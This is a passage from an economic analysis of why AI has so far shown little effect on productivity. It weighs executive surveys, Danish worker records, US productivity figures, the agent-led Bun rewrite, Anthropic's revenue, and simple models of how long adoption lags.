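If firms' hidden investment is holding productivity down, the returns should eventually appear in company results and national statistics. The broadest survey of companies found little sign of them by the start of 2026. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the same questions of executives, mostly chief executives or finance directors, at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The American and British surveys recruit participants by telephone and don't pay them, which helps to keep out impostors. In paid online surveys of executives, as many as 80% of respondents may not be who they claim to be.

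### What executives report

About 69% of the firms used AI, and the executives used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% of the executives never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five hours. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a smaller rise or fall, or no effect. About 89% chose no effect, and more than 90% said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. The economists estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years, counting each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%.

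These answers could miss small gains. An executive who suspects that AI has raised sales per employee by half a percent has to choose between "no effect" and a band that goes up to 5%, and many would choose "no effect". If every firm reporting no effect had gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%. Sales are also an awkward measure of office work, because an insurer whose claims handlers work faster doesn't necessarily sell more policies.

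| Country | Firms using AI | Effect on employment, last three years | Expected productivity gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | −0.14% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | 0.9% |

Executives in countries where more firms use AI have not reported larger gains so far. Australian executives reported the largest gain, at 0.49%, compared with 0.24% to 0.29% in the other three countries. But only 602 Australian firms took part, and the economists did not weight those firms' answers by number of employees, although they did so for the other countries, so the difference may mean little.

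Executives in the four countries expect an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they report for the last three. The expected gain is just under half a percentage point a year, close to Cowen's guess for economic growth. They also expect to employ 0.7% fewer people, or about 1.75 million fewer across the four countries, so output would rise by only 0.8%. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people.

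About 60% of executives expect no effect on productivity. Most of the average expected gain comes from the 12% who expect a gain of more than 5%, who contribute 0.9 percentage points (0.12 × 7.5%). If they are too optimistic, the average forecast is also much too high.

British executives' sales forecasts have been informative, but they exaggerate the differences between firms. Firms that predicted 10 percentage points more sales growth than others grew by 4.9 points more on average. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the effects of AI. American employees who answered the same questions as the executives expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9%, but thought AI would increase their employers' workforces by 0.5%.

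### Why finance chiefs report larger gains

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, in the same months and got a much higher figure. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026.

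But the economists also asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and headcount, and calculated a second productivity figure from the answers. This put the 2025 gain at about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. A finance chief whose staff close the monthly accounts in four days instead of five may reasonably call them more productive, although the firm has sold nothing more. Much of the difference between the two surveys therefore comes from what executives mean by productivity.

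The results also depend on how each team calculates its average. If nine out of ten firms report no gain and the tenth reports 18%, the average is 1.8%. Yotzov and colleagues count any gain above 5% as 7.5%, so their method would give 0.75% for the same firms. Finance and technology companies are common in the American sample, and that survey's main results count every firm equally. Baslandze and colleagues regard the two surveys as broadly in agreement, which seems right.

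They are less convincing on why the 1.8% is so much larger than the gain implied by revenue. They think revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't yet reflect better quality. That may be part of the reason, but the 1.8% may also be an overestimate, since the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Revenue for 2026 should help settle this. The executives expected the implied gain to roughly double, and to exceed 2% in finance and highly skilled services. If the implied gain stays at 0.4% to 0.8%, a delay in revenue will be a poor explanation for the gap.

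Most of these firms have spent little on AI. More than 40% invested nothing in 2025. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. The most common reasons for not investing were immature technology (42%), untrained staff (36%) and privacy concerns. Gains were larger at firms where executives wanted AI to help develop products or reach customers than at firms where they mainly wanted to cut costs.

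### Effects on profits

A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey had a more favourable result, with 37% of organisations reporting some effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax, or roughly operating profit. That is more than three times the share of executives in the four-country survey who reported any effect on productivity. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) reports the McKinsey result alongside employees' own impressions.

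The two shares are hard to compare. McKinsey's respondents seem to be heavier users, since 88% of organisations in its 2025 survey used AI. "Any" effect includes a gain as small as a tenth of a percent. Profit can also rise without any gain in productivity, for instance if a company raises its prices. A company that can't trace a saving through its accounts may report no effect even if there was one, so Loran goes too far in concluding that nearly two-thirds of organisations have gained none of the value. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, and Loran advises boards on transformation.

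Her own experience is more informative about the delay. She worked with an airline on software that planned crews, aircraft and passengers together. Once the airline's controllers were accepting half of its recommendations, they took another 18 months to accept almost all of them, even though the software had already proved its value. This is one case, told by someone who worked on it. Controllers responsible for passengers' lives should also be slower to trust software than people who write marketing copy.

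Job cuts may further delay the benefits of AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes a study of five years of employee reviews, company finances and layoff announcements. American companies that invested in AI often announced job cuts as well, and share prices hardly moved in response. Companies whose employees wrote more favourably about AI were also more productive. The article's author concludes that layoffs make workers hostile to AI and cancel out its benefits. But low productivity could be the cause of the bad reviews, since workers at a struggling company may well dislike everything it introduces.

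### Eleven occupations in Denmark

The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard avoids some of these problems because it combines workers' answers with official records of their pay and hours. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people to take a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces replied. All worked in one of eleven occupations in which chatbots can plausibly save time: accountants, customer-support staff, financial advisers, human-resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

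Workers used chatbots much more when their employers supported it. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one at work, 28% did so daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Some of this gap is probably because employers supported chatbots where staff already wanted them.

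Chatbots also created entirely new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers had done nothing about chatbots, and for about 17% of those whose employers were active. These users drafted new kinds of content, checked the chatbot's output, or wrote rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks. For example, a compliance officer might have to check letters that her colleagues had drafted with a chatbot.

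Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared, a method called difference-in-differences. If users' pay rises by 6% and non-users' pay by 5%, the estimated effect is one percentage point, assuming the two groups' pay would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In the March 2026 version of the study, which follows pay and hours up to December 2024, the estimates are all close to zero. The study finds no significant effect in any of the eleven occupations, among daily users, or among people who report large time savings.

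The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%, but the productivity gains could still be real. If a worker saves 3% of her time, as in the better studies of office assistants, and her employer passes on a third of the gain as pay, she earns 1% more, an effect that could easily go undetected in the study. A worker who saves an hour a day saves more than 12% of her time, and passing on a third of that would raise her pay by at least 4%. So the lack of any effect among people who report such savings suggests that they exaggerate, that their employers keep nearly all of the gain, or that the time goes into work that brings no extra pay. Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell which, because their data on company revenue end in 2022.

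The Danish records do show that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, by the equivalent of about four full-time workers in every hundred. Many moved into IT support or clerical work, where formal qualifications matter less. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers. People often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may not be the cause. Even if they were, four workers in a hundred earning 12% more would raise average earnings by only about 0.5%.

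Hiring, employment and total pay also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Denmark is a good place to look for such effects, because employers can hire and fire easily and most workers in these occupations negotiate pay every year. But the records stop before companies began using AI agents widely, so they show only that two years of chatbots were not enough to produce a difference between these workplaces.

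### Young workers as an early sign

A company can stop hiring juniors long before it has reorganised its work, so fast adoption might show up in junior employment before it shows up in productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025, using American payroll data, that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22-to-25-year-olds by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. Yotzov and colleagues note that this estimate accounts for shocks affecting a whole firm. For example, a general hiring freeze would not by itself produce the result.

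If AI caused the decline, some employers must have gone from having access to AI to reorganising work around it in under three years. The best evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard find a similar decline there among early-career workers in exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it, since they treated young workers the same way other firms did.

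The decline in young workers' employment is so far weak evidence of fast adoption. Employers, including some that hadn't adopted AI, might have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss this, and the decline would then reflect managers' expectations of AI rather than their progress in using it. Technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, and if they hired juniors in particular, the later correction would fall on the same young workers.

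### Whether the harvest has begun

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had appeared in the national figures. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve model, concluded that the economy was moving from investment into a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. He also described a small group of users whose AI agents did in hours what used to take weeks.

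His argument relied on a revision to the jobs figures. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had grown well. But the cut of 403,000 jobs was only about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls, and it changed measured productivity by about as much as American executives thought AI had changed it in three years.

In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, close to Brynjolfsson's estimate. Growth for 2025 as a whole was lower, at 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. The fourth-quarter comparison is higher because growth was fastest from the spring onwards, and those quarters count for less in a whole-year average.

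The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest figures, from 5 November. The 3.6% is an annualised rate, meaning that productivity would grow by that much in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace of about 0.9%.

| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Average, late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
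| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Growth over the latest year was faster than before the pandemic but no faster than the average since. A harvest should bring faster growth than that, but the figures don't refute Brynjolfsson, because the year to the third quarter of 2026 starts just after a very strong spring and summer. 2025 is also an odd time for a harvest under his own model. The harvest should follow a slowdown in the growth of AI investment, but Baslandze and colleagues found that many more firms planned to start investing in 2026.

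Explanations other than AI fit the timing at least as well. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the start of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any office could have reorganised around it. Fortune attributes the rise since 2021 mainly to remote work, or to causes such as downsizing at technology companies. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* cites economists who blame American trade and immigration policy for reducing both the demand for workers and the supply. If companies can't find staff, they may drop their least valuable work first, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

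According to the same article, spending on AI probably drove the strong growth of mid-2025. That would be a different effect from a rise in office productivity, because a company that builds a data centre adds to national output whether or not its customers' office staff get more done.

The best evidence that AI is having an effect comes from the information and communication industries. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, points out that their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell. He accepts that earlier job cuts corrected excess hiring during the pandemic, but says the cuts have continued through a boom and concludes that AI is contributing a great deal. These industries use AI the most, but they also sell it, so demand for AI raises their output even if AI doesn't make their own staff more productive. Looking at the wider economy, Torsten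 Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that month that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 is 1.3 percentage points above the earlier average. Estimates of AI's effect give some idea of how much of that difference AI could explain.

| Source of the estimate | AI's effect per year | Share of the 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
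| Executives in four countries | 0.1 points | 7% |
| American finance chiefs, less skilled services and industry | 0.4 | 31% |
| Hours of AI use, with a gain of 25% per hour | 0.46 | 35% |
| American finance chiefs, finance and highly skilled services | 0.8 | 62% |

The first and third rows spread a total over three or three and a half years, so they understate the effect in 2025 if most of it came late in that period. The last row covers only the industries with the largest gains. AI may well account for a quarter or a third of the acceleration, but most of it probably has other causes.

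### How large an effect would have to be

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that the national figures can't show a small effect. Suppose growth typically differs from its average by σ percentage points, and that economists compare n recent years with m earlier ones. To stand out from chance at the usual 95% level, the difference between the two averages has to be about

d = 2σ√(1/n + 1/m)

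The period from 2007 to 2019 is twelve years, so m = 12. The table uses two assumed values of σ and treats the years as independent of each other.

| Years of new data (n) | Smallest visible rise, σ = 1 | Smallest visible rise, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

So even with the lower value, AI would have to add about one percentage point to growth every year for five years. That is twice what executives in the four countries expect and more than the 0.75 points a year that American executives expect. If using AI raises output per hour by a quarter, people would have to use it for another 4% of working hours each year. Since 2024, the share of working hours in which people use AI has risen by a little over one percentage point a year.

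By the same test, the rise in average growth from 1.5% before the pandemic to 2.2% since could still be chance. The rise is 0.7 percentage points, and over seven years it would have to be at least 0.95 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annualised 1.4%, then raised the estimate to 2.1% three months later. In the previous round of annual revisions, it lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 may also change, because it came out before the Commerce Department raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, as RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports.

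Even a clear rise in national productivity wouldn't show that AI caused it. Comparing industries is more promising, because the effect is less diluted where people use AI most. If AI added three points a year to productivity growth in industries that make up a fifth of the economy, and nothing elsewhere, national growth would rise by 0.6 points. On the assumptions above, it would take more than a century to distinguish that rise from chance. In the affected industries, the three-point rise could be distinguished from chance after three years, even if growth there varied twice as much as in the whole economy.

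## What could make the lag short

The lag could be shorter for AI than it was for electric motors and office computers, because AI can do some of its own installation and many offices had already moved their files online when it arrived. With the earlier technologies, people had to tear out the old shafts and connect the computers to the mainframe. Competition from new firms with no old procedures to replace could also shorten the lag.

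### Offices that had already gone online

The pandemic led many firms to do part of the preparation for AI before ChatGPT existed. Staff who worked from home needed secure connections and files they could reach from anywhere, and AI tools require much the same. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tests whether this preparation made firms quicker to adopt generative AI. He uses nearly all American online job advertisements from January 2017 to September 2024 to measure how often each firm offered remote or hybrid work and how often it mentioned generative AI.

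A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a firm's job advertisements offering remote work in 2021–22 increased the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. So if one firm offered remote work in 20% of its advertisements and a similar firm did so in 60%, the second would later mention generative AI in about 16 more of every 1,000 advertisements. Between occupations in the same firm, the effect of a 10-point rise was 0.7 points.

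Well-run firms might be quicker to adopt both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore used only the differences in remote work that came from competition for staff. A firm whose rivals in the labour market offered remote work had to offer more of it too, whatever its managers thought of technology. He found similar effects when he instead used the differences that came from long commutes before the pandemic. The method is careful but not conclusive, because a firm whose rivals favour remote work may also copy their use of AI.

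The effect was strongest in industries that depend on information and decisions, such as finance and business services. Remote work led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with more such people took up generative AI faster. The effect was also much larger at firms that had ordered staff back to the office. Schubert thinks remote work had gone badly at these firms and that they used automation to make up for it. But bosses who issue such orders may also be more inclined to push AI on their staff.

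Job advertisements show what firms planned and whom they wanted to hire, but not how much existing staff used AI or whether they produced more. Schubert's data also end before agents became common. The boost is largely in the past, since firms that prepared during the pandemic have already benefited. The rest still have to pay for the preparation, and Schubert expects the gap between the two groups to widen.

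### Agents that do the installation themselves

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. He was tired of crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. The programming language Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of code written in another language, and he estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it into Rust. They could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime, so he would never have started.

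In May 2026, AI agents rewrote the software project Bun in the programming language Rust in 11 days (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Sumner first spent three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a written guide. Then he tried it on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. When he ran the agents on every file, they began undoing each other's work within minutes, and he had to change their instructions.

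After that, 64 agents working in parallel finished a first draft in about two days, but none of it worked. The agents cleared roughly 16,000 errors in about half a day, mostly while Sumner's team slept, and spent about five more days getting the program to pass its tests. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, or about one engineer's annual salary.

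Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that was not yet on sale, so this is a company's account of its own product. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison provided some outside support by finding signs of it in his own copy. This suggests the translation works well enough for a widely used product, though some faults take longer than a few weeks to appear.

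Even in a project this favourable, writing the code was no longer the slow part. The first agents started on 4 May, and the 11 days of coding were only a quarter of the time before Claude Code's users received the new version. Other Bun users had still not received it in a regular release by 19 July, when the latest was from 12 May.

Gergely lists what another company would need to repeat the Bun rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how it will turn out. Bun's tests make about a million separate checks and are written in a different language from the program itself, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The agents had an exact target because the new program had to do whatever the old one did.

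A bank's thirty-year-old payment program may have few tests, and the people who understood it may have retired. Agents could record the old program's inputs and outputs, then use the records to test a replacement. But the old program does some of its work, such as closing the accounts, only once a year. A fault in the replacement could also send money to the wrong people, so the bank would probably run both programs side by side for a long time.

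Faster programming also doesn't speed up the rest of a project. If agents did the programming for the insurer's windscreen project in 11 days, the first claim would go through after a little over nine months instead of twelve. The larger effect may be on projects that firms now dismiss as hopeless. Sumner's realistic alternative to using agents was to keep fixing crashes one by one, and many banks are in the same position with their own old software.

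### Hiring an AI instead of a person

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, doubts that such obstacles explain much of the lag. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI is easier to take on than a person because it can read a company's files and messages in minutes, and every copy can share what the others know. An employer also can't be sure how good a job applicant is, but it can test a model once and then use as many copies as it likes.

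Patel reasoned that if a model could do an employee's job, companies would adopt it more readily than they hire people. Companies hire all the time even though hiring is difficult, and he put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. Since companies mostly haven't adopted models this way, he concluded that the models must lack some ability that employees have.

He thinks AI models can't learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, its work is about a seven out of ten, and he can't coach it to do better. So he still pays people for work that is entirely reading and writing text.

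Amodei replied that diffusion is real and gave Claude Code as an example. Any programmer can set it up easily, yet start-ups adopt such tools many months before a large food seller does. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, senior managers have to agree that it is worth, say, $50 million, and someone has to plan how 3,000 programmers will start using it. He described what he sees among customers as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast".

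This is a good answer to the strongest version of Patel's argument. Every firm gets the same Claude Code, so its abilities alone can't explain why some firms adopt it later. Those abilities may explain part of the difference, because AI helps less with old code, as He and colleagues found at the software company, and large firms have more old code.

The comparison with hiring also leaves out that firms already have routines for taking on employees. A new claims handler signs a standard contract and gets a login on her first day, and everyone knows who is responsible if she pays the wrong person. Few firms have such routines for agents. Copying an agent also copies its faults, so a mistake that one handler would make only on her own claims could be repeated across all of an insurer's claims. This gives the insurer good reason to be more careful with its first agent than with its next employee.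 But most of this caution comes from agents being new. Once insurers and courts have dealt with a few hundred cases, the next firm should need much less time to adopt agents.

Amodei argued that reading can often make up for a model's lack of experience at a company. When Claude Code reads a company's code, it takes in what a new programmer might need six months to learn. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is in the code, whereas no file records why his editors cut one joke and keep another. Amodei expected models to take in more at once, and thought there was a good chance that they would learn continuously on the job within a year or two.

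Figures from Anthropic help weigh the two explanations. The company had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that it lowered this estimate after analyzing a million chats and a million requests from customers' own software, all from November 2025. In the customers' software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours.

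Allowing for failures cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and also allowing for bottlenecks, the tasks that AI can't speed up, cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Using the midpoints, failures removed 0.7 points and bottlenecks 0.4. By that measure, weak models were the larger problem in late 2025, as Patel argued. But both adjustments assume that firms have already adopted AI widely, so neither includes the time lost to lawyers and security reviews. Models have also improved since then, so bottlenecks should now matter more relative to failures.

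Amodei allows for a lag. He guessed that AI at the level of Nobel laureates across many fields was one or two years away. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after it arrived. He could "stretch it to five years" but doubted it would take that long. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, is more cautious. He told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI would keep improving very fast but that diffusion would "likely be more challenging than people think".

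### New firms in place of old ones

A start-up doesn't have to reorganise, because it can build its procedures around AI from its first day. The American factory study found that young firms coped better with AI than old ones. Start-ups could also raise overall productivity by taking customers from slower competitors, even if those competitors never changed.

Anthropic is an extreme example of a young firm that works this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff wrote more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and the same employees produced more after adopting new AI tools.

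Agents worked six hours for each human hour, but the company did not become seven times as productive. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they now spend time building tools to keep track of it. Early in 2026 Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier, which is a rapid increase but his own guess. Anthropic's staff wrote the study about the product they sell, and value may not grow as much as the amount of code or the number of contracts.

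Revenue per employee is not conclusive evidence here. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates that Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. The figure is so high mainly because demand for Claude is strong and computers do the work that customers pay for. A start-up that sells insurance or legal advice doesn't get that boost from using AI well.

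To illustrate how long displacement would take, suppose new insurers built around AI have 1% of the market today, and the ratio of their sales to those of established insurers grows at a steady rate. These growth rates are invented.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Time to reach 10% of the market | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 years | 25 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 11 years |
| 100% | 3½ years | 6½ years |

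Even if they grow 50% a year, a rate few industries have sustained for long, the newcomers need more than a decade to win half the market. A new insurer also needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims, and most customers can conveniently switch only once a year. A small software business faces fewer obstacles and could displace its competitors much faster.

Some established firms will respond before they lose business to newcomers. An insurer that sees a newcomer settle windscreen claims in an hour can copy the procedure or buy the newcomer. In most industries the threat of displacement will probably affect adoption sooner than displacement does, because it gives managers a reason to approve the projects they have been putting off.

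### What AI companies' revenue shows

Amodei's main evidence of fast diffusion is Anthropic's revenue, which he says grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Those figures are annualised rates. Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

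Anthropic's IPO filing, made public on 26 October 2026, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. The same group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

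These figures suggest that most of the growth came from existing customers. If revenue rose from 1 to 14 in a year, old customers account for about 9 of the 14 and new ones for 5. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but it points to much deeper use. The share of American working hours in which people use AI grew far more slowly, by about half in two years. Both can be true because an agent that works alone all night adds to Anthropic's revenue without adding to the hours people spend using AI. A few heavy users can also raise revenue substantially while most workers use AI no more than before.

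Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of licences. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid for what they used, not for licences that might go unused. The company also wasn't selling far below cost in the first half of 2026, when its operating loss was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue. A year earlier, its loss was larger than its revenue.

But Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't prove that its customers benefit. If an insurer spends $1 million on agents that save it $500,000 of work, Anthropic's revenue rises by $1 million and the insurer is worse off. The insurer might keep spending for a year or two before it notices. Spending that lasts is better evidence, because many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Most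 of the growth is too recent to show whether it will last.

The revenue is also concentrated, with five customers providing about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. If some of them sell AI products, part of the revenue depends on the decisions of their own customers, who may still be experimenting.

Growth has also slowed. According to thezvi, revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, an increase of almost 150%. At 45% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, which is still very fast but well short of tenfold. thezvi blames the slowdown on competition from OpenAI and weaker models, and expects growth to recover. Customers who moved to OpenAI would still be using AI, so one company's sales growth can slow while AI adoption continues.

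Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Peck reports Slok's supporting data, which show flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. "Zero" is an overstatement, because a flat average can include some firms that gain and others that lose, and competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers without raising their margins. Even so, a large payoff across many companies should be visible by now in one of the two figures.

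Anthropic's revenue can grow fast while the averages stay flat because the company is still small relative to the economy. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion. If nearly two-thirds of that comes from the United States, as in 2025, the American share equals around 0.14% of the country's output of a little over $30 trillion. If every dollar spent brought three dollars' worth of work, the net gain would be 0.28% of output, which would be excellent for the customers but too small to see in the national statistics.

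Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They too think the effects on national productivity are small so far.

Anthropic's filing lists resistance to change as an obstacle, and the company also allows for delay when it buys computing power. Amodei explained that data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to order them before he knows what customers will buy. If he ordered enough for revenue of $1 trillion a year and the company earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore orders less than he would if he were certain of the growth he hopes for. These orders are better evidence of his confidence in fast diffusion than a forecast would be, because he could lose the company if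 he is wrong.

### Whether better models make firms wait

A firm that expects better and cheaper agents next year has a reason to do nothing this year. Among the American finance chiefs in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, immature technology was the most common reason for not investing. A simple rule shows when such waiting makes sense. Let C be the cost of redesigning a procedure today, d the share by which that cost falls each year, and b the yearly benefit. Waiting one year saves dC and loses b, so, ignoring interest, the firm should wait as long as

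dC > b

Suppose the redesign costs $1 million and would save $200,000 a year. The rates of decline are again invented.

| Yearly fall in cost | Best time to start | Cost at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Now | $1,000,000 |
| 40% | In two years | $360,000 |
| 80% | In one year | $200,000 |

Faster progress lengthens the wait up to a point. Beyond that point it shortens the wait, because the cost soon falls so low that waiting longer would save little. Progress also makes some projects worthwhile that would otherwise never happen. If the redesign saved only $50,000 a year, it would take 20 years to pay for itself at today's cost, and few managers would approve it. With costs falling by 40% a year, the firm should start in five years, when the redesign would cost about $78,000.

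Relearning can cancel the gain for firms that start early. An insurer might design a procedure with three separate checks because the current agent makes many mistakes, then find that the next agent needs only one. If the insurer had to spend $400,000 on revisions every two years because of new models, it would lose the whole benefit of $200,000 a year. A sensible insurer would begin with the parts that any later agent will need, such as clean data and clear rules on who may approve a payment, and put off the more elaborate ones.

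Agents also make early mistakes easier to undo. Sumner remarked that until very recently, he couldn't reverse the choice of programming language for a project like Bun. Once agents can translate the whole program in 11 days, a poor choice is much easier to correct, so there is less reason to put off choosing. Amodei reports that many large companies take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, which they didn't do when Anthropic sold them only access to its models. He is selling the product, but it makes sense that a company would speed up its legal review for something that plainly works.

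Firms that wait to use AI probably slow adoption more over the next year or two than over the next ten. Waiting may also make the S-curve of adoption steeper, since firms that hold back for the same reason are likely to start at about the same time.

### A fixed lag and a shrinking one

Electrification suggests a lag of a certain number of years. If agents do part of the reorganisation, the lag depends on how fast they improve, and on how much of the work only people can do. As an illustration, take a reorganisation that would last ten years at today's pace. A share h of it consists of decisions and negotiations that always take the same time. Agents do the rest, and their speed doubles at regular intervals. If the two kinds of work are evenly mixed throughout, the reorganisation takes

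T = (1/k) × ln[(e^(10hk) − (1 − h))/h]

years, where k is 0.35 if the agents' speed doubles every two years and 0.69 if it doubles every year. With h at zero, the formula becomes T = ln(1 + 10k)/k.

| Share that only people can do (h) | Speed doubles every two years | Speed doubles every year | Agents' work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 0 years |
| 20% | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2 |
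| 50% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If agents do all the work, their improvement cuts a ten-year lag to three or four years. If people do 80% of the work, even instantaneous agents save only two years, because the human work still takes eight. People who expect a short lag and people who expect a long one could therefore agree about how fast agents will improve and disagree about how much of the work people will have to do.

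In this example, a firm that waits spends less time on the project but finishes later. In the row with 50% human work and a doubling every two years, a firm that starts at once needs 6.7 years. A firm that starts four years later has agents four times as fast and needs 5.5 years, so it finishes almost three years after the first.

Bun was close to the top row, since one engineer could make every decision himself. The windscreen project is near the bottom, because three of its four jobs belong to security staff, lawyers and the compliance department. Assuming a two-year doubling, a ten-year reorganisation with that mix of jobs would take a little over eight years.

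The human share can change too, and not only because agents improve. If every insurer has to work out for itself who pays for an agent's mistake, each spends months on the question. A single court ruling or industry-standard contract could settle it for all of them.
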